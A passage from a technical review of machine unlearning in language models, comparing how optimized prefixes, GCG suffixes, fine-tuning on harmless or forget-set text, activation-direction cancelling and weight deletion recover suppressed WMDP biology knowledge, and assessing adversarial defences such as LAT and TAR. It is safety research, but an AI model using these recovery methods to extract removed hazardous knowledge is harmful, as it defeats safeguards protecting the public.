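Łucki and colleagues adapted their prefix search to the defence and found a much smaller gap between prompts and fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune the same three Zephyr-7B models that they had attacked with prefixes. Training went through the examples three times, one example per step, so five examples took 15 steps and ten took 30. They also tried cancelling the directions that unlearning had added to the activations, and deleting the small share of weights that did most to suppress the answers. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, with the recovered fraction in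 brackets. The original model scores 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimized prefix | 53.9% (0.70) | 46.0% (0.47) | 49.0% (0.58) |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (0.94) | 47.4% (0.51) | 57.3% (0.81) |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% (0.92) | 52.7% (0.66) | 57.0% (0.80) |
| Cancelling directions | 64.7% (1.01) | 45.1% (0.45) | 50.7% (0.62) |
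| Deleting weights | 54.0% (0.70) | 40.4% (0.31) | 50.4% (0.62) |

For RMU, the prefix recovered 70% of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning on five examples recovered 94%. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, prompts recovered 18% and tampering recovered 70%. The most likely reason the prefix recovered more than their prompts is that Łucki and colleagues designed their search to get around RMU's noise.

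Adaptation may not be the whole explanation, because Diamant and colleagues ran nominally the same search on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B and recovered only 7%. Either RMU is harder to get around on that base model or their search was weak, as it was on Zephyr-7B. Running the original search on the RMU models that Che and colleagues released would help show which is true.

For NPO, the prefix did about as well as fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, and slightly better with the chat template (49.4% compared with 47.6%). Feng and colleagues describe fine-tuning as an upper bound on what other attacks can achieve, but this short run was not one. An attacker with full control over the weights could in principle reproduce the effect of any prompt, but 15 steps on five examples may not be enough. More training widened the gap again, and fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples led all three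 models to recover completely.

Doshi and Stickland tested both prompting and fine-tuning on models unlearned with RMU and LLMU. Few-shot examples mainly got the models to answer more often, while fine-tuning on unrelated data restored almost all of their original performance.

Finding a prompt can also take more computation than fine-tuning. Che and colleagues' GCG searches needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, while fine-tuning took at most 50 training steps. An attacker who can edit the weights therefore has little reason to look for a prompt.

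### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the attack might reteach the knowledge instead of revealing what unlearning left behind. This concern is strongest when the attacker trains on the forget set, which may contain the facts being tested. It can also apply to other data. Feng and colleagues found that training Phi-1.5 on some TOFU authors raised its accuracy on authors it had never been trained on. In an unlearned model, a tester could easily mistake such a gain for recovered knowledge.

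Several results in the comparisons above are hard to explain as the attack teaching the model new facts. Training on ten harmless biology examples raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%, though those examples are very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of test questions. (Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% result to five retain-set examples, but those five came from the forget set.) Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, which adds no facts, raised its score to 54.0%. The evidence is less complete for the NPO model, which scored 40.4% after weights were deleted and 45.1% after directions were cancelled. Attacks that add no training data therefore recovered less than half of what it had lost.

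Running the same attacks on the original model is another way to check whether the fine-tuning data taught the tested facts. Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, from 70% to 71%, while prompts raised it by five. If the data taught many of the facts, the original model should have gained more. But it may already have known most of what the data could teach, so this check can miss facts that the data taught the unlearned model.

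O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, while unlearned models regained most of their scores within a few dozen steps, often on harmless text. The models and training settings differ, so the step counts are only roughly comparable, but one would expect a difference this large if the filtered models had to learn the material and the unlearned models only had to regain access to it.

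### Training on text that leaves out the answer

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied what they call benign relearning, in which the attacker fine-tunes on related text that doesn't contain the answers. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each author, they chose one book, set aside every question that mentions it, and fine-tuned the model on some of the remaining questions.

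One of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan", and the fine-tuning text mentioned only the first. When given a sentence listing his books, the unlearned model supplied "Tensor Law" before fine-tuning and "Le Petit Sultan" afterwards, a title that would be very hard to guess from the other questions. The attack recovered over 70% of the missing titles after light unlearning and fewer after longer unlearning. It was also less successful with more than 40 steps of fine-tuning.

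A simpler experiment shows that fine-tuning on text without the answer can restore it. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then used unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off so that "Anthony" appeared but "Mark" did not. If the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, 17 steps of this training restored it in every test. With three appearances it returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the association between them intact, so training the model to produce "Anthony" again also restored "Mark".

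The training text also had to be related to the forgotten material to restore it reliably. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, a list of women's names did so in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%.

Hu and colleagues then tried fine-tuning on publicly available information. For WMDP, they had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from public articles and checked that these didn't answer the test questions. They asked 70 questions without answer options, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. In one set of runs that used LoRA for unlearning, fine-tuning raised the score from 1.67 to 5.2 for gradient ascent, from 1.09 to 5.2 for GradDiff, and from 1 to 5.08 for NPO. This recovered 83% to 85% of the score lost with each method.

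These replies are free text, so the models did more than pick multiple-choice letters. But the unlearned models had been writing near-gibberish, and training on any ordinary prose might have raised their scores by making them fluent again. Another test avoids most of this problem. The researchers made Llama-2-7B memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the characters, which can't teach a model the novel's exact sentences. Its continuations then matched the original wording much more closely, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO.

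### Facts that don't help to predict each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. After perfect removal, the weights would contain no clue to which year is right.

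Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that don't help to predict each other, and unlearn all of them.
2. Split the facts at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training part.
4. Ask about the test part.

If the facts really are independent, the training can only undo a general tendency to suppress this kind of fact, since it can't teach the test answers.

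The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B, with 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. The facts came from MMLU, WMDP, the years of twentieth-century events, and invented birthdays. Many WMDP questions overlap, so filtering left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The experiments compared GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on random wrong answers, with the strength of each set so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%.

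For everything the model had learned in its original training, they report a recovery rate of at least 88%. This is a ratio of two accuracies:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The recovery rate makes recovery look larger than the recovered fraction does, because it gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 70% and the fine-tuned unlearned model scores 61.6%, the recovery rate is 0.88. If unlearning had lowered accuracy to 25%, the recovered fraction would be 0.81. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would score 25%, which is still a recovery rate of 0.36. Even so, a recovery rate of 88% makes it unlikely that these methods had removed most of the knowledge.

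The invented birthdays provide the control that WMDP lacks. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of these birthdays and fine-tuned it on the training part. Its best score on the test part was 31.2%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing, given that there were so few questions and that this was the best result from several settings.

The attack also failed to recover most of the birthdays after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, with recovery rates below 35%, though the rate for RMU was still high. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase are shallower and easier to erase. Tests on TOFU, which teaches its facts in the same way, could therefore overstate a method's robustness on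 knowledge from the original training.

This result comes from only one data set and was sensitive to duplicates in it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the information. The result reversed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question. The corrected result differs from Hu and colleagues' success with book titles in TOFU. Questions about one author are related to each other, unlike the invented birthdays, and the TOFU models were only lightly unlearned, so there was less to undo.

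Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack can recover knowledge that is definitely still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still got 82% of the others right. The attack raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The attack could still miss facts that an unlearning method hides separately, each in a different part of the model.

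### Letters and sentences

The test format affects fine-tuning results as well as prompt results. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned RMU and NPO models on harmless biology. Both came close to the original model's accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter, but not when scored by the most probable wording of the answer, where NPO fell furthest short. Recovery also took fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the text used for unlearning.

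Hu and colleagues found a similar split for RMU. Fine-tuning easily restored the unlearned model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences with the forgotten information. The WMDP scores above may therefore overstate how much usable knowledge an attacker gets from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' TOFU and Harry Potter results don't have this weakness, because the model had to write the title or passage itself.

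### A model behind an interface

If outsiders can only send text, a successful prompt attack shows what a user could extract, while a failed one shows only that this particular prompt didn't work. RR, for example, stayed at 28% under five prompt attacks but reached 66% after tampering, which shows that the knowledge was still there. The company could not honestly describe it as removed. But the 66% doesn't show that some prompt could extract the knowledge, and perhaps none can.

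Resistance to fine-tuning is better evidence of unlearning than resistance to a handful of prompts, since fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best known prompt on 64 of 65 models. This evidence counts only if the model remains usable and the tester has tried several learning rates and kinds of training text. Even then it isn't a guarantee, since there were five exceptions under the private attack.

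Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. Hu and colleagues consider this a realistic route for their attack. A filter on uploaded data might not stop it, because the attack can use harmless biology articles, which contain nothing to flag. A company that offers this service needs to meet the standard for open weights.

### A model with open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so a low score under prompt attacks is very weak evidence of safety. A high score is still useful, because it shows with little effort that the unlearning has failed and no further testing is needed.

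No method can keep a model at 25% forever, since an attacker with enough hazardous text can teach the subject to any capable model. A better measure is how much text and training the attacker needs, compared with what they would need to teach a model that never had the knowledge. By that measure, the methods that lost over half of their effect after one training step on harmless papers are much worse than the filtered models.

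## Unlearned models trained to resist attack

Most unlearned models regain much of their score on the removed knowledge after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, and some regain it under a well-chosen prompt. To prevent this, developers use adversarially trained unlearning, in which a program searches at each training step for a way to bring the knowledge back and the model is then trained to withhold the answer anyway. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues described one version, latent adversarial training (LAT), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). LAT attacks the model's activations rather than the prompt.

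### An attacker inside the model

Split the model at one layer. Let $f_\theta$ stand for everything up to that layer and $g_\theta$ for everything after it, so that the model normally computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$ for a prompt $x$. The attacker adds a vector $\delta$ in between. For unlearning, the training problem is then

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \kappa} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

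where $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the forgotten answer $y$. The inner step looks for the shift that makes the answer most likely, and the outer step changes the weights to make it unlikely even with that shift. Developers usually add a retain loss as well. (This is the formula from Yuan and colleagues with one correction: they call $L$ the negative cross-entropy, but the signs only work with the ordinary one.)

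Suppose ordinary unlearning has lowered the probability of "historical fiction" as Carmen Montenegro's genre to 0.01, a loss of 4.6. By that measure, the model has nearly forgotten the genre. If a small shift in the activations raises the probability to 0.4, the loss under attack is only 0.9, and training still needs to increase it.

The number $\kappa$ limits the length of the shift $\delta$. Without a limit the attacker would always succeed, because a large enough shift can make a model output any answer, including one it never learned. Sheshadri and colleagues find the shift by projected gradient descent, which moves $\delta$ a little in the most damaging direction and shortens it whenever it exceeds the limit.

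Attacking activations takes much less compute than attacking tokens. A token search has to propose swaps and test them one by one, while gradient descent can adjust activations directly. Yuan and colleagues use six gradient descent steps for each batch of training examples. A GCG search takes thousands of forward passes, so running one at every training step would be hundreds of times slower.

This shortcut is justified because a prompt can only affect the answer by changing the activations, so a model that withstood every possible shift would withstand every prompt. But LAT covers only shifts shorter than $\kappa$ at the chosen layer, and a hundred-token prefix or a long conversation may move the activations much further. The training also covers many shifts that no prompt could produce, and resisting those may make the model lose useful knowledge for no benefit.

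### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

In their Latent Adversarial Unlearning framework, Yuan and colleagues combined this training with gradient ascent to make AdvGA and with NPO to make AdvNPO. They attacked the fourth layer and weighted the forget and retain losses equally when they used both.

The combination suits NPO in particular because NPO's updates shrink once an answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model. If "historical fiction" had an original probability of 0.9, then with $\beta = 1$ the weight on that example falls to 0.02 when its probability reaches 0.01. At 0.4, the answer's probability under attack, the weight is still 0.62. AdvNPO should therefore keep suppressing facts that NPO would barely change.

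The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, the real-world knowledge benchmark that Yuan and colleagues also used to test their suffixes. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer. The attack questions were written by hand to try to get around unlearning, and the last column covers related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Plain questions | Attack questions | Neighbouring facts |
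|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 63.0 | 48.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 19.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 52.2 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 76.5 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 25.5 | 22.1 | 16.5 | 70.5 |

Yuan and colleagues claim an improvement in forgetting of over 53.5% and a loss of neighbouring knowledge of less than 11.6%. Both figures are close to the averages for their six AdvNPO models, which are 53.9% and 11.9%. Individual models often fall short of these claims. Four of the six lost more than 11.6% of neighbouring knowledge, and the worst lost 15.7%. These losses add to those NPO had already caused. Compared with the original model, AdvNPO without a retain loss scored 28% lower on neighbouring facts, twice the drop for NPO.

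AdvGA did less well, improving forgetting by 9% to 18% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version without a retain loss cut the forget score from 52.4 to 30.2, but it also cut the scores on neighbouring facts from 41.4 to 24.3 and on a general test of factual knowledge from 48.7 to 28.8. These last two drops seem to conflict with the claim of almost no effect on general abilities.

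The table is also weak evidence of robustness. The NPO model scored lower on the attack questions than on the plain ones, so the attacks weren't recovering anything that a direct question would miss. AdvNPO lowered scores on all three kinds of question by similar proportions. The results mainly show stronger unlearning, which a developer might also get by running NPO for longer.

Some evidence suggests that AdvNPO offers a better trade-off than that. With a retain loss, NPO lowered the average forget score by 30.6 points and the neighbouring score by 11.1. AdvNPO lowered the forget score by another 24.9 points and the neighbouring score by only another 6.0. This is encouraging because one would normally expect the last part of the forgetting to do the most damage to neighbouring knowledge, but a proper comparison would train NPO until it did as much damage as AdvNPO.

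The suffix attack is a better test. Yuan and colleagues attacked ten AdvNPO models with suffixes optimized on the test questions themselves, an advantage few real attackers would have. The suffixes still gained something against these models, but only a little over half as much as against ordinary NPO models, even though the AdvNPO models had forgotten more and so had more for an attack to bring back. Part of this difference may come from damage, since a model that has lost more neighbouring knowledge is worse at using clues in a suffix. Suffixes found on the original model gained very little against AdvNPO, which matters for a company that keeps its weights private.

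Two further experiments, each on a single unlearned model, raise doubts about why the method works. Attacking early layers worked best, but attacking the input vectors, before the first layer, had no benefit. Yuan and colleagues explain that shifting the input vectors alters the whole prompt, whereas a real suffix only adds to it. This explanation seems incomplete, because a shift at layer 4 also alters every word of the question.

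They also varied the number of steps the attacker takes. Adding steps improved forgetting up to a point, then made it worse. With zero steps, the attack is just a small random vector, but even that improved on ordinary unlearning, so some of the benefit comes from disturbing the activations without searching for a harmful direction.

### RMU with and without adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues also combined LAT with RMU, letting the attacker shift activations only while the model trains on the forget set. Che and colleagues trained RMU with and without LAT, using the same learning rate, layers, noise strength and retain weight, so their comparison is the cleanest available test of what the adversarial part adds. The table combines Che and colleagues' results with those of Jang and colleagues, who tested models from the same collection.

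| Test | RMU | RMU+LAT |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 26% | 32% |
| Best prompt attack | 34% (+8) | 39% (+7) |
| Best tampering attack | 57% (+31) | 64% (+32) |
| MMLU | 59% | 60% |
| MT-Bench (written answers, 0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Jang and colleagues: plain questions | 27.3% | 30.0% |
| Best of ten altered versions | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 100-question sample of MMLU | 53.3% | 50.1% |

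This experiment shows no gain in robustness from adding LAT to RMU. RMU+LAT scores higher than plain RMU under both kinds of attack, but most of that difference existed before the attacks. The attacks added almost the same number of points to each model, so LAT made little difference by that measure. LAT looks worse when measured by the fraction of lost points recovered. RMU+LAT had lost only 38 points before the attacks, and tampering restored 84% of them, compared with 70% for plain RMU.

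The higher starting score may be a side effect of the training. The attacker works against forgetting at every step, so the same amount of training could remove less knowledge. A tester could resolve most of the doubt about the comparison by repeating the attacks on saved versions of the two models that have equal starting scores.

LAT's failure to stop fine-tuning is easier to explain than its failure to improve resistance to prompts. The simulated attacker shifts activations while the weights stay fixed, so the training doesn't teach the model to resist fine-tuning, which changes the weights. LAT may not have helped against prompts because RMU's noise is already so large that a bounded shift hardly disturbs it, in which case the model would learn little from the simulated attacks.

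Jang and colleagues' ten versions include translations into Farsi, German and Korean as well as the rewordings and filler text. None raised RMU+LAT's score by more than two points, but plain RMU was just as steady, so we can't credit adversarial training for this. The translation results are hard to interpret without the original model's score in each language. Che and colleagues also tried translation and long runs of worked examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

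Exam scores give little support to Jang and colleagues' suspicion that general damage explains part of RMU+LAT's steadiness. RMU+LAT scored only three points below plain RMU on their small exam sample, and Che and colleagues found it one point ahead on the full exam. The two groups may have used different saved versions, but there is no good evidence that LAT itself did extra damage.

### TAR and resistance to fine-tuning

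TAR simulates the attack that LAT leaves out. At each training step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few steps, and the training then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have failed. In simplified form, TAR replaces the shift $\delta$ with a change to the weights:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[L\big(A_K(\theta);\, x, y\big)\right]$$

Here $A_K(\theta)$ is the weights after $K$ steps of simulated fine-tuning, and $L$ is the loss of that fine-tuned model on the forgotten material. Further terms protect the model's other abilities. Che and colleagues used 200 training steps with $K = 16$, for a total of 3,200 steps of simulated attack.

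The TAR model scored 29% under the best prompt attack and 36% under the best tampering attack, where every other method scored at least 57%. The paper also reports that only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's score by more than ten points, but 36% is only eight points above its score of 28% before the attack. The 36% may leave out that run, so TAR's true worst case could be somewhat higher.

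Che and colleagues call the TAR model's resistance unremarkable because the model can hardly write. But writing badly doesn't by itself protect a model from fine-tuning. GradDiff's model writes just as badly and does about as well on the multiple-choice exams, yet tampering restored most of its biology score. TAR's training evidently did something that ordinary damage does not.

TAR's forgetting was fairly selective on multiple-choice tests. It kept about three quarters of the original model's margin over guessing on MMLU, but only 7% of the margin on hazardous biology. Its resistance to fine-tuning might be much less selective. A model that had become hard to teach anything would also resist relearning biology, but it would be useless to customers who want to adapt it. Fine-tuning TAR and the original model on TOFU's fictitious authors would test this. If TAR learned facts such as Carmen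 Montenegro's genre as quickly as the original did, its resistance would be specific to the forgotten subject.

The damage doesn't seem to be limited to one training run. Jang and colleagues tested a separate TAR model as well as the one from Che and colleagues' collection, and the two scored 47.4% and 49.6% on the MMLU sample. Both models' scores stayed steady under the prompt attacks.

The length of the attack also matters. Only four of the nine fine-tuning runs went beyond the 16 steps that TAR had trained against, but an attacker can run thousands of steps. Che and colleagues cite concurrent work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues as further evidence that people can easily undo defences built to resist tampering.

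### Random noise

Yuan and colleagues found that even a random shift helps, so developers might be able to train without an attacker. Dang and colleagues also train with random noise, but they add it to the harmless text to address a different problem, which is that unlearned models often fail on innocent questions that happen to contain a forgotten term. When they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of a virus from the forget set, Adaptive RMU's score fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. Training with noise brought it back to 56.6%.

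For RMU and Adaptive RMU, the method changes only the retain term. It adds a fresh random vector $\delta$, with an average of zero, to the original model's activations $h_0(t)$ before the unlearned model tries to match them. Averaged over the noise, the new term is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left\|h_\theta(t) - (h_0(t) + \delta)\right\|^2 = \left\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\right\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2$$

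The last part doesn't depend on the weights, so the noise leaves the average goal of training unchanged and only makes the individual steps more erratic. An adversarial shift can change that goal, because the attacker chooses it anew to suit the current weights. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect random noise to prevent attackers from recovering the forgotten knowledge.

In one case, however, noise training seems to protect the model. Under the adapted prefix attack, using a prefix built from cybersecurity text, Adaptive RMU scored 41.3% on the biology questions without noise training and 34.2% with it. With a prefix built from biology text, the score fell similarly, from 43.9% to 34.6%.

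The same noise made plain RMU more vulnerable, raising its score under the biology prefix from 30.9% to 42.8%. For NPO, noise raised the attacked score from 32.2% to 49.7% with one kind of retain loss and lowered it from 52.9% to 32.4% with another. Swings of this size in both directions probably depend more on whether each search happened to find a good prefix than on the models. Dang and colleagues conclude that noise training does not consistently improve or weaken resistance to recovery attempts.

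Models trained with the noise relearned the unlearned knowledge faster when fine-tuned on the forget set, and they generally recovered more of it when fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues suggest that the noise smooths the loss, so small changes to the weights have more predictable effects and an attacker's training progresses faster.

### Resisting both kinds of attack

Among the adversarially trained models that Che and colleagues attacked with both prompts and tampering, only TAR resisted both, but it lost its ability to write. RMU+LAT still writes well, but tampering recovered most of the knowledge it had been trained to forget. AdvNPO has the most promising balance between forgetting and damage, but a suffix test doesn't measure its resistance to fine-tuning.

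Newer methods try to build in resistance with less computation. Dang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chongyu Fan and colleagues that uses sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss. This is again a min-max problem, but the attacker slightly changes the weights directly, so training needs no simulated fine-tuning run. Dang and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Yan, Liu and Jiang that aims for smoothness in two spaces at once. A convincing test of either method would include a prefix search known to break RMU, fine-tuning runs much longer than those used in training, and a check that the model can still write and still learn harmless subjects.

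## Whether different attacks rank the methods alike

In the comparison by Che and colleagues, prompts recovered almost none of the knowledge that RR was meant to remove, while tampering recovered almost all of it. RMU ranked sixth of eight methods for robustness to prompts but second for robustness to tampering. If rankings often change this much between attacks, a developer can't use one kind of test to choose the most robust method.

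### Prompts and tampering compared over eight methods

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table ranks the eight methods by accuracy under attack, and the most robust method, which has the lowest accuracy, gets rank 1. RMU+LAT and PB&J tie for third and fourth place under tampering, so each gets 3.5. $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks.

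| Method | Best prompt attack | Rank | Best tampering attack | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27% | 1 | 67% | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| RR | 28% | 2 | 66% | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| TAR | 29% | 3 | 36% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| RepNoise | 30% | 4 | 65% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| PB&J | 32% | 5 | 64% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| RMU | 34% | 6 | 57% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| ELM | 38% | 7 | 71% | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| RMU+LAT | 39% | 8 | 64% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

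The last column adds up to 96.5, and with $n = 8$ methods the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 96.5}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.15$$

Without GradDiff and TAR, whose models can hardly write, the correlation is about −0.2. Che and colleagues don't report either coefficient; both are calculated here from their rounded scores. With only eight pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6.

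Even the sign of the correlation depends on small choices in the analysis. The correlation is about +0.3 if the same models are ranked by the points each attack added instead of by their final accuracy.

Many of the ranks also rest on differences that chance could produce. On $N$ questions, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1{,}273}} \approx 0.013$$

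or 1.3 points for a score near 30% on the full biology test. Che and colleagues don't state how many questions they scored. They used 64 to build attacks, and scoring the other 1,209 would still give 1.3 points, but a smaller sample would give more. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.8 points, so a gap of less than 3.6 could easily be luck.

By that standard, the four best methods against prompt attacks, from GradDiff to RepNoise, are tied. PB&J is also tied with RMU, and ELM with RMU+LAT. Under tampering, five methods lie between 64% and 67%. Giving tied methods the same rank changes the correlation to about +0.4. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the two rankings agree overall.

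Some differences between methods are large enough to trust. RR scores six points lower than RMU under prompt attacks and nine points higher under tampering, and both gaps are more than three standard errors. ELM does badly against both kinds of attack.

The tampering order may be due to LoRA rather than the losses, however. Che and colleagues followed each method's original recipe, so they used LoRA for GradDiff, ELM and RR, the three methods with the highest scores under tampering. If the order were random, these three would take the last three places only once in 56 times. Changes made through LoRA may be easier to undo, and retraining RR without LoRA would test this.

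### What 65 checkpoints add

Che and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from all 65 of their saved models. Four of their tampering attacks (deleting unimportant weights, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and shifting the activations or the input vectors) tended to work better on the models where prompt attacks also worked better.

But 56 of those models are additional checkpoints from the same eight training runs, and one is a published TAR model. Different strengths of one method can produce a positive correlation even if the methods themselves rank in opposite orders. Suppose the original model scores 70%, and two methods, A and B, each lower this in stages to 65%, 45% and 25%. Prompts always recover 10% of the lost points from A and 30% from B, while tampering recovers 90% from A and 70% from B. Then A is more robust to prompts and B is more robust to tampering at every stage. Yet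 across all six models, the correlation between the points gained by prompts and by tampering is 0.57, because no attack can recover many points from a model that lost few.

Che and colleagues weighted each model by its unlearning score, so the early checkpoints count for less. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. They also warn that their data points aren't independent, and use the p-values only as a rough guide.

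They then looked for patterns across all 11 attacks with principal component analysis. They made a table of the points gained, with one row per model and one column per attack. They subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. The analysis then finds the combinations of columns along which the models differ most. Three combinations account for 89% of the variation, so three numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of the 11 gains.

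This means that the attacks have a lot in common, but one ranking may not fit them all. A ranking needs a single number per model. With three components, a model can do well on one and badly on another, so its rank under an attack depends on how much each component contributes to that attack's results. Che and colleagues mention no rescaling of the columns, so attacks whose gains vary widely probably also count for more in the 89% than attacks that gain little.

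The first component separates adversarial fine-tuning, meaning LoRA or full fine-tuning on biology papers, from all the other attacks. The prompt attacks correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so running five of them adds much less information than five unrelated attacks would. Pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning resemble the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. This helps reconcile the two results, because the tampering column in the table above uses the strongest attack on each method. In most cases that is probably adversarial fine-tuning, the kind of tampering least like prompting.

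Tampering results can still help a tester predict the worst prompt attack. Che and colleagues made this prediction from the results of four attacks and tested it on methods left out of the calculation. Including tampering attacks among the four improved their measure of fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering attacks were less useful for predicting results on a different biology test, from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of them added little to the prediction after the researchers accounted for each model's WMDP score.

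### Twelve methods on one base model

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Chongyu Fan, the lead author, also led the work on SimNPO, one of the twelve. They attacked each model with an enhanced version of GCG and fine-tuned it in two ways, for 100 steps on the forget set and for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as maths problems and classifying film reviews.

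How well methods resisted prompt attacks matched how well they resisted training on the forget set more closely than how well they resisted training on unrelated data. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because prompt attacks and forget-set training both use material from the forgotten subject. Che and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with their prompt attacks behaving more like fine-tuning on harmless data.

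The studies differ in three ways that could explain this. Che and colleagues compared points gained, while Fan and colleagues appear to have compared accuracy after the attack, which includes whatever the model could already answer. For the harmless training, one study used Wikipedia text and the other used sets of unrelated tasks. Che and colleagues also had several checkpoints per method, while Fan and colleagues had one model per method. Recalculating the correlations of Che and colleagues with one checkpoint per method would take little work, because they released 64 of their models.

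Fan and colleagues also report that NPO resists fine-tuning on the forget set better than RMU does, but resists fine-tuning on unrelated data less well. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally withstood prompt attacks better than RMU and RR. Part of this resistance may come from damage to the models, as Fan and colleagues suggest. Their NPO model scores 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for RMU, and when they asked it one WMDP question without requiring a letter as the answer, it repeated a meaningless string.

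Damage to the model also makes it hard to interpret a test in which they stored the weights at lower precision, a common way of making a model smaller. They used MUSE Books, a benchmark in which the model first learns the contents of some books. Lower scores mean the model retains less of what it was meant to forget. With four-bit weights, NPO's score rose from 2.1 to 30.3 while RMU's fell from 24.4 to 8.2, which reversed their order. But RMU's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so compression had mostly just made the model worse. On WMDP, the same compression changed neither method's score by more than a point.

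### Attacks adapted to the defence

The attacks tested by Łucki and colleagues agree much better with each other. The optimized prefix, the two short fine-tuning runs, cancelling directions and deleting weights all ranked NPO as the most robust, the refusal-trained model second and RMU last. Five random rankings of three models would all match about once in 1,300 times. When the prompt used the chat template, however, the prefix attack ranked the refusal-trained model above NPO.

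Three models are too few to support a general rule, but the result suggests why other comparisons disagree. Łucki and colleagues designed their attacks with unlearning in mind, and their prefix got around RMU's noise. Che and colleagues ran short prompt searches that they did not adapt to any method. A weak search measures how hard a method makes it to find a working prompt, while fine-tuning measures something closer to how much knowledge is left, so there is little reason to expect the two to rank the methods alike.

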